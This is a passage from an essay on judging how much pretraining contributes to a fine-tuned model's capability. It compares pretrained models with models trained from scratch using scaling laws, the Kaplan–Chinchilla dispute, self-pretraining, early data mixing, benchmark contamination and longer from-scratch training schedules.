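Take a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the size and training length of Meta's Llama 2 7B. Training it uses 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² operations. The law gives a loss of

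1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.0660 = 2.065.

Nearly three-quarters of the reducible loss comes from the network's limited size. At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss 2.6 times as much as 1% more training tokens.

To find the cheapest route to 2.065, divide the reducible loss of 0.2475 in the proportions above, which makes the size term 0.1269 and the data term 0.1206. Then

N* = (482.01/0.1269)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 1.96 × 10¹⁰,

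D* = (2085.43/0.1206)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 3.84 × 10¹¹.

A model with roughly 20 billion parameters would therefore reach the same loss after 0.38 trillion tokens. Training it would take 4.5 × 10²² operations, 54% of the original compute.

Suppose that a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.065 on a new body of text after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens, and that the law above describes that text. Its savings ratio is 100 when compared with a copy of itself trained from scratch, which needs 2 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. The ratio falls to 54 in compute and only 19 in tokens when the comparison is with the from-scratch model that reaches that loss using the least compute. That model is nearly three times the size of the copy, so the common worry that a copy is wastefully large is mistaken here.

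Whether the copy is too large or too small depends on the target, as the next table shows for the same 7-billion-parameter network.

| Target loss (nats) | Tokens the copy needs | Copy's compute | Cheapest model | Least compute | Least compute as share of copy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 7.8 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 billion parameters, 24 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 46% |
| 2.29 | 35 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.1 billion parameters, 66 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 83% |
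| 2.17 | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 6.9 billion parameters, 142 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 100% |
| 2.065 | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 20 billion parameters, 384 billion tokens | 4.5 × 10²² | 54% |
| 2.03 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 30 billion parameters, 579 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10²³ | 17% |

The percentage in the last column is also the savings ratio that the compute-optimal model would give if the copy gave a ratio of 100. The two models give the same ratio at a loss of 2.17, but the copy's ratio is six times as large at 2.03. The copy can't reach losses below 1.999, though larger networks can.

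The lower rows matter most for recent pretrained models, because developers deliberately train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), lists Llama 2 7B at about 286 training tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B at about 1,875. The models in the table that need the least compute all have between 19 and 23. The survey points out that the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects a model to answer billions of queries has good reason to make it smaller, because each query then costs less. An evaluator who wants to know how much training a task takes has no such reason, and copying the size of a model like Llama 3 8B would mean using a size chosen partly to reduce running costs.

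The figures for the 2-trillion-token and 15-trillion-token runs are extrapolations well beyond the data behind the law, which came from runs on 5 to 500 billion tokens and models with at most a little over 16 billion parameters. The law also breaks down for large networks trained on very little text. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. A copy trained from scratch on a very small dataset may therefore do much worse than the law predicts.

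### How much a wrong size costs

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, derive a formula for the cost of a bad split. Let r be the model's size divided by the best size for the compute it used. In the notation of the loss law, its reducible loss exceeds the best possible by the factor

Φ(r) = [β/(α+β)]·r^(−α) + [α/(α+β)]·r^β,

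and the share of the compute that does useful work is Φ^−(1/α + 1/β).

The best use of 8.4 × 10²² operations would have been to train a 27-billion-parameter model on 520 billion tokens, so r = 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This gives Φ = 1.117, and raising that to the power −5.6 gives 54% again. The larger model would have reached a loss of 2.039, only 0.026 nats lower than the smaller model's, so a difference in loss that looks negligible on a graph can correspond to nearly a factor of two in compute.

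Φ is flat near its minimum. With the constants above, a model half or twice the best size reaches a loss that an optimally sized model could reach with 84% of the compute. That share falls to 52% at a quarter of the best size, and to about 18% at ten times or a tenth of the best size. An experimenter therefore doesn't need to know the best size precisely, because an error of up to a factor of two changes a savings ratio by less than the uncertainty in most other choices.

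Published models show a penalty of about the predicted size. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models at 20 tokens per parameter and compared them with Pythia, an open series of models each trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.720 with 6.1 × 10²¹ operations. With almost the same compute, a Cerebras model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 1.704. According to the curve fitted to the Cerebras series, a well-sized model could have matched the Pythia model's loss with about 70% of the compute. The penalty formula, with constants from a different body of text, gives 79%.

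The same check applies to the chess example, whose from-scratch copy had 1 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens, far too few for a network that size. If chess games followed the constants for ordinary text, a compute-optimal model would match the copy with about 58% of its compute, and the savings ratio would fall from 100 to 58. The earlier example assumed that a smaller network needed only a fifth of the compute, which is possible only if chess follows quite different constants.

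### The dispute over the optimum

Anyone who used a scaling law to choose a from-scratch model in 2021 would have chosen a much larger one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times larger but would train on less than twice as many tokens. The field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about one token per parameter.

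Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed after training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They found that each doubling of model size should come with a doubling of training tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher's score.

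Under the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 47 billion parameters could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute. An evaluator who followed the 2020 advice at Gopher's scale would therefore have overstated the from-scratch compute, and so the savings ratio, by roughly a factor of two. The two rules diverge further as compute grows.

It took two more years to find out why the studies disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate schedule, since Kaplan's team did not match the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a related explanation, that the 2020 study extrapolated from the early stages of training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the matter directly. They reproduced the 2020 law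 on two datasets and then corrected one thing after another until they got the 2022 law. Three corrections were enough:

- They counted the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small network this layer is a large share of the total.
- They shortened the warm-up, which had taken up too much of the smaller runs, as it also did in the transfer study by Hernandez and colleagues.
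- They tuned the optimiser separately for each scale.

Careful learning rate decay turned out not to be essential. This result comes from reproducing the error and removing it, so it deserves more weight than explanations based on reading the two papers side by side.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of its parameter counts. The two explanations overlap, because the last layer also grows with the vocabulary and both omissions distort small models most. The transfer law of Hernandez and colleagues also excludes embedding parameters, so anyone combining it with a current scaling law has to convert the model sizes first.

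The 2022 study also contained an error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways, and the third, fitting the loss law, disagreed with the other two. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph, refitted the law, and got about 20, in line with the other two methods.

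They traced the problem to the fitting software, which stopped too early because the original team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

With the original constants from the 2022 paper, the model that matches the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with the least compute has 15 billion parameters and trains on 0.73 trillion tokens. It uses 79% of the 7-billion-parameter model's training compute, compared with 54% for the optimal model under the corrected constants. An evaluator who used the original constants would therefore conclude that comparing against a same-size model inflates the savings ratio by a factor of 1.3, when the better estimate is 1.9.

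### Newer data and different skills

The rule of 20 has held up fairly well. Dey and colleagues confirmed it on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original guidance still holds under a range of deliberate changes to the analysis.

The best ratio is lower on newer data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), based on more than 500 training runs, puts it at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large collections of filtered web text, with no clear trend as compute grows. Better text may explain part of the difference, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower ratios for higher-quality data. It can't explain all of it, because within each collection the ratio was about the same for text with no further filtering as for carefully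 selected text.

The difference hardly affects a savings ratio. An experimenter who uses 20 tokens per parameter when 11 would be best wastes about 3% of the compute, according to the penalty formula.

The best split also depends on what the model should learn. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. At each level, they compared how models of different sizes did on 19 datasets that tested either factual knowledge or code. The best models for factual questions were larger, and trained on less text, than the best models for code.

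Part of this came from the training mixture. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code in the data from about 11% to over 80%, the best model size for code went up, and adding more factual text similarly raised the best size for knowledge. But the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code when each made up the same share of the mixture. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, so a network needs more parameters to store them. That would fit the examples here, since the rules of chess are more compact than the facts of virology, but they tested neither subject.

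They also measured how much the estimated best network size depends on the text used to measure the loss. It varied between validation sets by more than 30% at the smallest scale, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and by more than 10% at the three largest scales. Under the loss law, a network that is 30% too large wastes about 2% of its compute, which is trivial compared with the sixfold error that a same-size copy can introduce. The 2% figure is only approximate for individual skills, because the usual two-term law fitted their skill data poorly and they had to use a separate curve at each level of compute.

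A from-scratch model for a savings comparison usually trains only on the target domain, so its data is more concentrated than any mixture in this study. The trend suggests that such a model should have more parameters than a general scaling law recommends, but the study's results don't establish how many more.

### From average loss to a particular capability

The constants depend on the text as well as the type of network. E, for instance, depends on how unpredictable the text is, so there is no reason to expect it to be 1.8172 nats per token for chess games or medical records. A trustworthy figure requires fitting the law to the target domain. The study that found 10 to 12 tokens per parameter trained 53 models for each dataset, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations. If the from-scratch model needs a lot of compute, fitting the law may still take much less than training that model.

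The form of the law could also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the benefit of more data depends on the model's size, whereas the usual law treats the two as independent. On one collection of training runs, when both laws were fitted to a restricted, L-shaped selection of runs, the new law's error on the most distant extrapolations was 1.6 and the usual law's was 9.8. When both were fitted to all the runs, the errors were 2.3 and 2.5. The choice of law therefore seems to matter most when there are few runs to fit it to, which is likely in a savings comparison.

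All these laws also assume that the model never trains on the same text twice. In the 7-billion-parameter example, the option that uses the least compute takes 384 billion tokens, and few narrow domains have that much text. Once a model trains on repeated documents, the laws no longer describe how much it improves.

Compute-optimal scaling laws describe average loss, but the evaluator usually cares about something more specific. The loss on virology papers is an average over grammar, reference lists and stock phrases as well as the facts that make the papers dangerous or useful. A model pretrained on general English has already learned the grammar, while a from-scratch model has to learn it from the papers. When the two reach the same average loss, they may have learned quite different amounts of virology. A savings ratio computed from that loss measures how much pretraining helped with the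 papers as a whole, not just with the virology facts.

Using a task score as the target avoids this but makes the compute needed for the from-scratch model harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of formula to model the Pythia models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. Predictions for the model with the most training compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of that compute. The exponent on compute was about 0.12 for k = 1 and about 0.38 for k = 10,000.

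Those exponents strongly affect any savings ratio. Halving the reducible part of the error, measured as the negative logarithm of the pass rate, takes around 300 times as much compute at the lower exponent and about six times as much at the higher one. Two evaluators using the same models and mathematics problems could report very different savings because one allowed more attempts.

### When one of the models starts pretrained

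The laws discussed so far describe training from random weights, so they apply only to the from-scratch side of the comparison. *Breaking Language Barriers* (Zheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) fits laws to both sides. The team trained models of 40 sizes, from 40 million to about 5 billion parameters, on a new language, which was Chinese in the main experiments. Some started from random weights, and others continued from models already pretrained on English (continual pretraining).

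The pretrained models learned faster at every scale. The one with 5.5 billion parameters needed 70 billion tokens of further training to reach the loss that a from-scratch model of the same size reached after 110 billion. That is a savings ratio of 1.57, or 36% fewer tokens, not counting those used for English pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues found much larger ratios for Python, in the hundreds, but they used far less fine-tuning data.

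The from-scratch model in this comparison trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the standard optimum, so giving it the same size as the pretrained model did little to inflate the measured savings from fine-tuning. Even if the best ratio for Chinese text were 11, a better-sized from-scratch model would need only about 3% less compute.

For the models that continued from English, the ordinary loss law did not fit well enough, and Zheng and colleagues replaced its data term with one that depends on both data and size:

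L = E + A/N^α + B′/(D^β′ · N^γ).

A positive γ means that a larger pretrained model gets more out of each token of the new language, as in the Python experiments. Repeating the earlier derivation with this law gives the condition

αA/N^α = (β′ − γ)·B′/(D^β′ · N^γ).

Extra parameters now reduce both terms, so other things being equal, the best split moves towards a larger model and less text. The constants B′ and β′ also differ from their from-scratch values, and the team reports that the best split for continual pretraining is markedly different overall.

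Even this law leaves out factors that affect the pretrained model. Zheng and colleagues found that the benefit varied with training length and the languages involved. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) models the loss as also depending on how much the new data differ from the old and how the learning rate falls during the run.

The compute-optimal size for adapting a pretrained model generally differs from the compute-optimal size for training a new one, so comparing the two at the same size and a given budget leaves at least one at a size that wastes compute. This matters to an evaluator comparing the most compute-efficient way of doing each. An evaluator studying one particular pretrained model can't use the best split of compute between model size and training data, because that model's size is already fixed.

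## What data should the from-scratch model be trained on?

Experimenters can use a scaling law to choose the from-scratch model's size and number of training tokens, but only after they decide what data to train it on. The model could train on the fine-tuning set alone, on the same set with self-pretraining first, on as much target-domain data as it needs, or on a general corpus with or without target data mixed in. The comparison answers a different question in each case, and some of the answers aren't relevant to latent capability.

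### The fine-tuning set alone

Training both models on the same examples shows how much pretraining helps someone who has no other data, such as a hospital with 5,000 labelled scans and no way to collect more. The result is usually a gap in scores, because once the from-scratch model has seen every example, it can only repeat them and soon stops improving.

One contributor to an AI safety forum similarly describes an ideal elicitation task as one whose dataset makes the target behaviour clear to a human reader but is far too small to train a network from random weights. This suggests a criterion that needs no savings ratio: if fine-tuning works with such a dataset, it must have elicited something that was already in the model.

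The contributor fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 256 tweets to label each one positive or negative, using a prompt that asked only for an "evaluation". The fine-tuned models could then do the same task in French. Their knowledge of French must have come from pretraining, since none of the tweets was in French and 256 yes-or-no labels carry at most 256 bits, as much as 32 characters of plain text.

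The general criterion is weaker than this example. Suppose someone invents a card game after a model's pretraining has ended, and writes 300 examples that explain in English which moves are legal. A pretrained model might well learn the game from them. A network with random weights would fail, because it would have to learn English from the same 300 examples. The criterion would then imply that the pretrained model could already play the game before fine-tuning, when it only had the background needed to learn it quickly.

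Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to show how so few examples can be enough. Suppose a model starts with 1,024 equally likely rules for a task, so it needs 10 bits of information to identify the right one. A single example that fits only one of the rules supplies all 10 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, so one such answer would identify the rule only by luck, but an answer chosen from 50,000 tokens can carry up to 15.6 bits. A network with random weights doesn't start with such a short list of rules. If it needs a million bits to single out the right behaviour, 300 one-token answers won't be enough, because they carry less than 5,000 bits in total.

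Donoway and colleagues treat a short list that includes the right rule as elicitation, since the examples only determine which of its competencies the model uses. But a rule can also be on the list because the model would learn it easily, as with the card game. The number of examples is the same in both cases.

A sounder argument compares the information in the fine-tuning data with that in the resulting capability. Suppose a model trains on 300 yes-or-no labels and then correctly answers 2,000 unrelated virology questions that each have four equally likely options. The answers contain 4,000 bits of information, but the labels supplied at most 300. Unless the rest was in the text of the fine-tuning examples, it came from pretraining.

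A limit on the number of trained parameters works in a similar way. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training between a few thousand and tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters hold 20 kilobytes, which is enough to store the rules of a card game but not a virology textbook.

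The criterion can also miss a latent capability. An evaluator could take a model that already plays chess very well and fine-tune it on the 2 billion tokens of chess that were enough for the from-scratch model in the running example. The dataset would fail the test, even though the model could play chess before fine-tuning.

The wording of the labels also affects the comparison. The forum contributor tried four pairs of labels for the same tweets, including the arbitrary "Horizontal" for positive and "Vertical" for negative. All four worked in French. When the prompt asked for the opposite of the usual evaluation, only the two natural pairs (1 and 0, "Positive" and "Negative") ever produced models that could do the task. The four pairs are interchangeable for a network with random weights, because it hasn't been trained on what any of the words mean. An experimenter can therefore change the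 pretrained model's result by relabelling the data, while the from-scratch result stays almost the same.

### The same set, with self-pretraining first

It is also hard in practice to prove that a dataset could never train a new model, because a failed run shows only that one way of training didn't work.

The from-scratch model can also be self-pretrained. It first trains on the inputs in the fine-tuning set without their answers, learning to fill in hidden parts of each input or to predict each token from the ones before it. It then trains on the answers. A film review labelled positive or negative provides one bit of label but perhaps a thousand characters to predict, so self-pretraining gets far more out of the same data. Comparing a pretrained model with a self-pretrained one shows how much of the benefit of pretraining depends on outside data.

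Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, tried this on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with very long inputs. One task is to evaluate a nested list of operations, and another is to classify photographs presented as a single line of pixels. Transformers had done badly on the benchmark compared with state space models such as S4, which keep a running summary of the sequence as they process it. The table gives average accuracy.

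| Network | From random weights | With self-pretraining first |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original settings | 53.7% | 81.3% to 81.8% |
| Larger transformer, newer method of encoding positions | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The larger transformer was almost 12 points behind S4 when both started from random weights, and about half a point behind when both had self-pretraining, which uses the task's own inputs. The transformer could learn from those inputs most of what had looked like an advantage of S4's architecture.

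The 28-point gain in the first row exaggerates the effect, though. The 53.7% comes from the benchmark's original 2020 results. The larger transformer scored much higher than that without self-pretraining, and self-pretraining improved its score by 12 points.

PathX, the hardest of the six tasks, involves tracing paths through images of 16,384 pixels. With the original settings, a transformer trained from random weights did no better than guessing. The same network reached about 88% accuracy after self-pretraining on the same images, and the larger transformer reached 85% without self-pretraining. Both results show that this dataset can train a new transformer, despite the original failure.

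Self-pretraining takes extra compute, so the gain might have come from longer training. Amos and colleagues checked this on two tasks by keeping the total number of passes through the data fixed and varying the share used for self-pretraining. Increasing that share from zero to a fifth raised the transformer's score from 75.0% to 84.5% on photographs and from 79.1% to 90.2% on film reviews. Larger shares made little difference. S4 gained up to 2 points on reviews and nothing on photographs. In most from-scratch runs, the network had already fitted its training examples almost perfectly and had stopped improving on new ones, so more passes would not have helped.

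Self-pretraining helped most when data was scarce, with the relative gain rising to as much as 30% when the team trained S4 on subsets of the photographs and reviews. Fine-tuning sets in capability evaluations are often small, so a from-scratch model without self-pretraining may be an especially poor comparison there.

Ordinary text pretraining helped less on this benchmark. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model averaged 68.0% after fine-tuning, while the same network trained from random weights averaged 62.8%. An experimenter who ran only those two would credit 5 points to pretraining on text, without learning whether the task's own data could have provided as much. The comparison puts Pythia at a disadvantage because its inputs were single characters and pixels instead of the tokens it was pretrained on.

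Language tasks, where pretraining on text ought to help most, give a similar result. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compared self-pretrained models with models pretrained on BookWiki, a collection of books and Wikipedia articles. The comparison used ten text classification datasets of between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes, and BookWiki was roughly 10 to 500 times larger than these. Self-pretraining did better on seven of the ten datasets with a small network called ELECTRA, and on five with the larger RoBERTa.

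They measured the benefit of self-pretraining as

(self-pretrained score − random-weights score) / (pretrained score − random-weights score),

so that 100% means that the task's own data did as much good as the outside data. The average for ELECTRA was 104%. For question answering, finding names in text and commonsense sentence completion, it was 71% to 78% with ELECTRA and 40% to 78% with RoBERTa. Outside data still made a difference on those tasks, but a comparison with random weights would have exaggerated it.

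The insufficient-dataset criterion can mislead when the from-scratch model starts from random weights. The clearest example is PAWS, a dataset for recognising paraphrases. ELECTRA scored 50.0% from random weights, which is chance, and 97.3% with ordinary pretraining, so by the criterion paraphrase recognition was latent in the pretrained model. But the self-pretrained model, which was pretrained only on PAWS, scored 97.5%. Pretraining on a sample of Wikipedia the same size as PAWS gave 97.4%, so the choice of pretraining text hardly mattered.

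Models with the same score may have learned different things. On a dataset of paired questions from an online forum, the self-pretrained and ordinary pretrained models scored 90.7% and 90.3%, but only one of them was right on 8.9% of the pairs. For two fine-tuned copies of the same model, that figure was about 5%. If a new model matches a pretrained model's score, that is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that it has acquired the same capability.

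*Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern for images. A network trained to identify car models from 8,144 photographs scored 35.3% when it started from random weights and 92.8% after self-pretraining on those photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images, gave 92.2% to 92.4%. On COCO, a dataset for locating objects in pictures, self-pretraining also slightly beat ImageNet pretraining. However, DINO, a technique that trains a network to give similar descriptions to different views of one image, did much worse on COCO than training the network to fill in hidden patches. On clip art and paintings, ImageNet pretraining with labels was still the best.

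Self-pretraining uses less data than ordinary pretraining but not necessarily less compute. El-Nouby and colleagues went through COCO's 118,000 images 3,000 times, for about 355 million image views, compared with 384 million in the standard ImageNet run. An experimenter who adds self-pretraining has to count it in the from-scratch model's compute, so it may greatly lower the savings ratio in examples while lowering the ratio in compute only a little, or even raising it.

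For some tasks, self-pretraining changes nothing. In the chess example, the from-scratch model already learns by predicting every token of every game, so a separate self-pretraining stage would just be more of the same training. Self-pretraining matters when fine-tuning trains the model only on answers or labels, as in most capability evaluations.

If a self-pretrained model does as well as the pretrained one, the comparison gives no evidence that pretraining supplied the capability, though the pretrained model may still have had it. If the self-pretrained model does clearly worse, outside data contributed something, which may be the capability or only useful background. These experiments used networks of up to roughly a hundred million parameters. Krishna and colleagues also say that GPT-3's performance without fine-tuning clearly suggests that knowledge transfers from pretraining. Their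 results are a reason to include a self-pretrained model in the comparison, but they don't show how it would perform against a current frontier model.

### As much target-domain data as needed

When the from-scratch model can train on unlimited target data, the comparison measures how much of that data pretraining replaced. Hernandez and colleagues measured this for Python. Unlimited data also prevents the from-scratch model from failing merely because the fine-tuning set doesn't cover the whole task.

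Donoway and colleagues illustrate coverage with the coupon collector's problem, in which each packet contains a random coupon and the collector wants the full set. If a task has n equally common concepts and each example shows one at random, seeing all of them takes about n ln n examples on average. For 1,000 concepts, the exact formula gives about 7,500. A set of 300 examples would cover only around 260 of them, so a new model trained on that set would fail most of the test however well it learned. If the concepts are unrelated and a model fine-tuned on the same 300 examples passes, it must have learned many of them before fine-tuning.

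Giving the from-scratch model 7,500 examples is a fairer test of how hard the task is to learn, if the extra examples exist and resemble the original 300. Python files are easy to find, but there may be no more examples of a rare disease or a company's private records, in which case the experimenter has to extrapolate from smaller runs.

### A general corpus, with or without target data

Someone building a replacement for a pretrained model they can't get would train a new network on general text as well as chemistry papers. This from-scratch model still starts from random weights, so all of its training counts, and the comparison shows how much training it would take to replace the pretrained model.

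The usual way to build one is to pretrain on general text and then fine-tune on the target data. With P and F again standing for the compute used in pretraining and fine-tuning, repeating both stages takes P + F, and the savings ratio is

(P + F)/F = 1 + P/F.

This is another form of Harding and Sharadin's comparison with pretraining compute, and unrelated pretraining text inflates the ratio in the same way. A large ratio of this kind shows that the model would be expensive to rebuild, which may matter to a regulator, but it is not evidence that the capability was latent.

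The replacement can also be built more cheaply than by keeping the two stages separate. In March 2026, researchers at a data-curation company reported experiments that included target data in pretraining from the start. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. In other runs, they replaced between 0.1% and 5% of the general text with the same target data, repeating it as needed, and then fine-tuned as before. At 5%, the model went through the target data about 33 times before fine-tuning.

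| Target domain | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | Pretraining tokens needed to match 200 billion without mixing | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 114 billion (1.75 times fewer) | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion (1.56 times fewer) | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion (1.40 times fewer) | 23% |

The larger model in the last column had the usual two stages. On proofs, the smaller model with early mixing overtook it.

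Early mixing works largely because it reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. When the model was fine-tuned on target data alone, its loss on new examples began to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the target data makes up a small part of each batch, and the general text around it keeps the network from memorising it. Models that had already been trained on the music 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than models that were new to it. Adding general text to the fine-tuning stage also helped, but it didn't eliminate the advantage of early mixing.

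Suppose that fine-tuning on the music takes five passes, or 1.5 billion tokens. A from-scratch model built in two stages needs 201.5 billion tokens to reach the same loss, so the savings ratio is 134. With early mixing and the same fine-tuning, it needs about 116 billion, and the ratio falls to 77. An experimenter who rebuilds the model in the usual two stages therefore overstates how much training it takes to replace it.

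The advantage of early mixing depends on how much target data there is and how unusual it is. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the advantage shrank in longer runs and sometimes became a disadvantage, because the model trained on the same music too many times. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the reduction in loss from early mixing grew from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the other pretraining text fell from 10% to 0.1%.

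A data-curation company has a commercial interest in showing that the contents of a pretraining corpus matter, but its researchers gave the two-stage models a reasonable chance by searching over learning rates and warm-up lengths and stopping before overfitting set in. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also provides some support. Its models with 70 million and 160 million parameters did better on code and mathematics when general text stayed in the mixture than when training switched entirely to specialised data. That experiment changed the mixture partway through pretraining, so it is evidence for mixing but not for an early start.

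The company also estimated that a specialised 1-billion-parameter model takes less total compute than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one after about 1 trillion tokens of use. The smaller model needs its own pretraining but uses less compute for each token it processes afterwards. This estimate helps a business decide which model to build, but it doesn't measure how hard the task is to learn.

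### Target data in the pretraining corpus

The pretrained model may also have been trained on target data during pretraining, because a large general corpus contains some of almost everything. If so, a ratio that counts only the fine-tuning examples leaves out part of the model's training on the task. In the chess example, the model was pretrained on 20 billion tokens and fine-tuned on 20 million, while the from-scratch model needed 2 billion tokens of chess. The next table shows how the ratio in chess tokens changes if some of the pretraining text was chess.

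| Share of chess in pretraining | Chess tokens in pretraining | All chess tokens the model saw | Savings ratio counting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 million | 100 |
| 0.1% | 20 million | 40 million | 50 |
| 1% | 200 million | 220 million | 9 |
| 10% | 2 billion | 2.02 billion | 1 |

In the last row, the pretrained model needed as much chess data as the from-scratch model, but had seen most of it before fine-tuning. This undermines the idea that general text taught the model chess. It also makes a latent capability more likely, because a model that has already trained on 2 billion tokens of chess can very probably predict chess moves before fine-tuning, but that earlier chess training would explain the capability.

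Filling in the second column requires finding the target data in the corpus, which is harder than searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They counted both exact copies and semantic duplicates, which are training items with different wording that would still teach a model how to solve the test question.

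For each question, the team found the training items most similar in content and had another language model judge whether they were duplicates. At least 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, had a semantic duplicate, as did every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The CodeForces share could be higher, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, along with all the data from later training. None of the standard filters for removing test questions would have caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

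Such duplicates can matter even when rare. The team fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose by about 20 points, as much as on the half with duplicates. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on questions without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on text that was merely similar to the questions made almost no difference. An evaluator who removes every known test question from the pretraining data may still leave enough closely related material to affect the result.

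Overall measures of similarity between two collections of text can't replace this kind of search. The data-curation company tried five of them on its three domains, and which domain came out closest to the general corpus depended on the measure. Only the loss of an ordinary pretrained model after fine-tuning ranked the domains correctly by how much early mixing helped, and an experimenter can't know that loss without fine-tuning first.

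Spiesberger and colleagues could at least search Olmo 3's training data. Most leading developers don't publish theirs, so an outside evaluator who finds a savings ratio of 100 for one of their models can't tell which row of the table applies.

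## How long and how carefully should the from-scratch model be trained?

Even with the right data, a from-scratch run understates what a new network can do if the experimenter ends training early or uses settings that suit fine-tuning. The savings ratio then comes out too high. Between 2018 and 2021, computer vision researchers found that several benefits of pretraining shrank or disappeared when the from-scratch model was trained for longer and with settings chosen for it.

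### Longer schedules in computer vision

In 2018, the usual way to build an object detector was to pretrain a network to classify ImageNet photographs and then fine-tune it on COCO's 118,000 images. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detectors from random starting weights. Apart from two changes, they kept the standard architecture and settings, which other researchers had optimised for pretrained networks.

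Besides the length of training, the comparison had to account for normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. The usual method works badly when each training step covers only a few images, as in object detection. A pretrained network can get around this by reusing statistics from its pretraining, but a new network has none. Both networks therefore used a method that works with small batches.

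The table shows average precision (AP), a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. Each row is a separate pair of runs.

| Training steps | Random starting weights | ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Stopping at 180,000 steps, a standard length for fine-tuning, would have made pretraining appear to add 3.5 points. After 540,000 steps, pretraining no longer had an advantage.

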